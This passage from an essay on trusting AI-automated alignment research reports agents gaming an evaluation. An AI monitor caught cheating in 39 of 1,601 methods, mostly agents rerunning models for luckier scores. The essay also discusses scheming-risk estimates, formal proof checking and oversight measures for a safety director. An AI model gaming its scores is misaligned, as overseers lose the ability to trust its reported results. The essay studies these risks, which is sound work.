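- An AI monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases the agent reran the same model and hoped for a luckier score. None became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.
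- The finding that the methods largely preserved general ability is weaker than it sounds. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check had only 200 questions on this skill and generally caught only drops of more than 11 to 13 points.
- The agents' ideas were very similar. On agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of the methods took the same basic approach. That does not prove that their errors were correlated, but a flaw in the approach would affect nearly all of them.

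The study is good evidence that agents can do useful alignment research when success can be tested, but not that the tests cover the failures that matter. Some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. Chen and colleagues also say their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise.

### Where people can only argue

How much this limits automation depends on how much alignment research resembles those ten problems. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, researchers try to improve a number, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. Other work resembles normal science, where researchers must interpret experiments but can make predictions and test them. Conceptual work, such as philosophy or overall safety strategy, can be evaluated only by thinking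 and arguing.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science but a weak record of judging conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that mostly empirical research could produce safe AI researchers as good as the best human experts. Those researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem, because they want to automate biology, product design and many other kinds of work that are hard to evaluate.

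Greenblatt doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the faults that are hardest to measure. Carlsmith also concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. So the two sides agree that this final step requires difficult judgement, and differ mainly over how much is needed before it. Bowkis and colleagues think that even tasks that look routine require judgement. For instance, an agent that searches for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for.

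Carlsmith suggests judging the process that produced the research as well as the research itself. If an agent works honestly and carefully wherever people can check, that is some reason to trust it elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm this good behaviour carries over without some way to evaluate the harder work. Their point is strong, but it also applies to human experts, whom people routinely trust on questions outsiders cannot check. However, people have far more experience of how human experts behave than of how a new AI model does.

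### Seventeen million checked lines

Research can be long and complex without being less trustworthy. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. No one could have read it all by the next day, when the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

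Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Without such checking, the proof's 17 million lines would be alarming, because even one error per million lines would mean 17 errors.

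Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, again written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that both versions passed every check and prove identical statements. The original is more than 200 times as long but equally correct. Its extra lines use computing time and make the ideas harder to find, but they don't make errors harder to detect.

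The checkers could also have faults, and Lean has had at least one bug that affected its reliability. Mathematicians therefore ran the Riemann proof through several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. A bug in one would be unlikely to appear in all the others, so their agreement is much better evidence than ten papers that make the same assumption.

Checking a proof does not show that it proves the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because the proof could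 pass every check.

In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's standard library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

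There is no agreed formal statement of "this AI is safe". A computer might prove that a program never deletes files outside its own folder, but that would not show that the AI running it gives honest advice. An honesty test that misses the most important lies has the same fault as the Fermat statement that didn't exclude zero.

### What an overseer can do

Suppose a safety director receives ten AI-written papers and an assessment that puts the chance of scheming at 1 in 4,100. She can first separate what she can check from what she must judge. Computers can verify any proofs and rerun the code, and staff can repeat the main experiments on held-out tests. That might leave a few judgements, such as whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour after release. She can give each one to several experts working separately, preferably people who have done well in blind tests of reviewers.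 The judgements will still be difficult, but they are easier to argue about one at a time than when they are spread across ten papers.

She should also ask which single assumption would undermine the most papers if it were wrong, and commission a study that doesn't rely on it. The study needs a different method, and ideally different people and another company's AI model. If the ten papers have a correlation of 0.5, one fully independent study of the same strength would lower the chance of scheming from 1 in 15 to 1 in 29, while ninety more papers like the first ten would lower it only to 1 in 17.

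Bowkis and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the amount of research people must review. An agent could design a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research, and a second agent could test how well they do so by using them to predict the original conclusions. People could then examine those few studies closely, whereas they would have to trust the agent's choice if it only picked the most important existing papers.

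Her stated uncertainty should include whatever she could not check. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the papers' common theory is wrong, she cannot report a risk below 1 in 50. She can also recalculate the risk with correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 and report the range, from 1 in 155 to 1 in 15. These numbers are rough, but reporting exactly 1 in 4,100 would be much more misleading.

Sometimes she should not rely on the assessment at all. If the developer decided beforehand to release the model only if the risk was below 1 in 1,000, papers that cannot show it is below 1 in 50 do not justify a release, however good they are. She need not conclude that the model is dangerous. The developer can keep using the older model, or test the new one with tight limits on what it can do, while researchers look for a different kind of evidence. Carlsmith worries that competing developers would find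 it hard to wait for long, which is a good reason to set the risk limit before the papers arrive.
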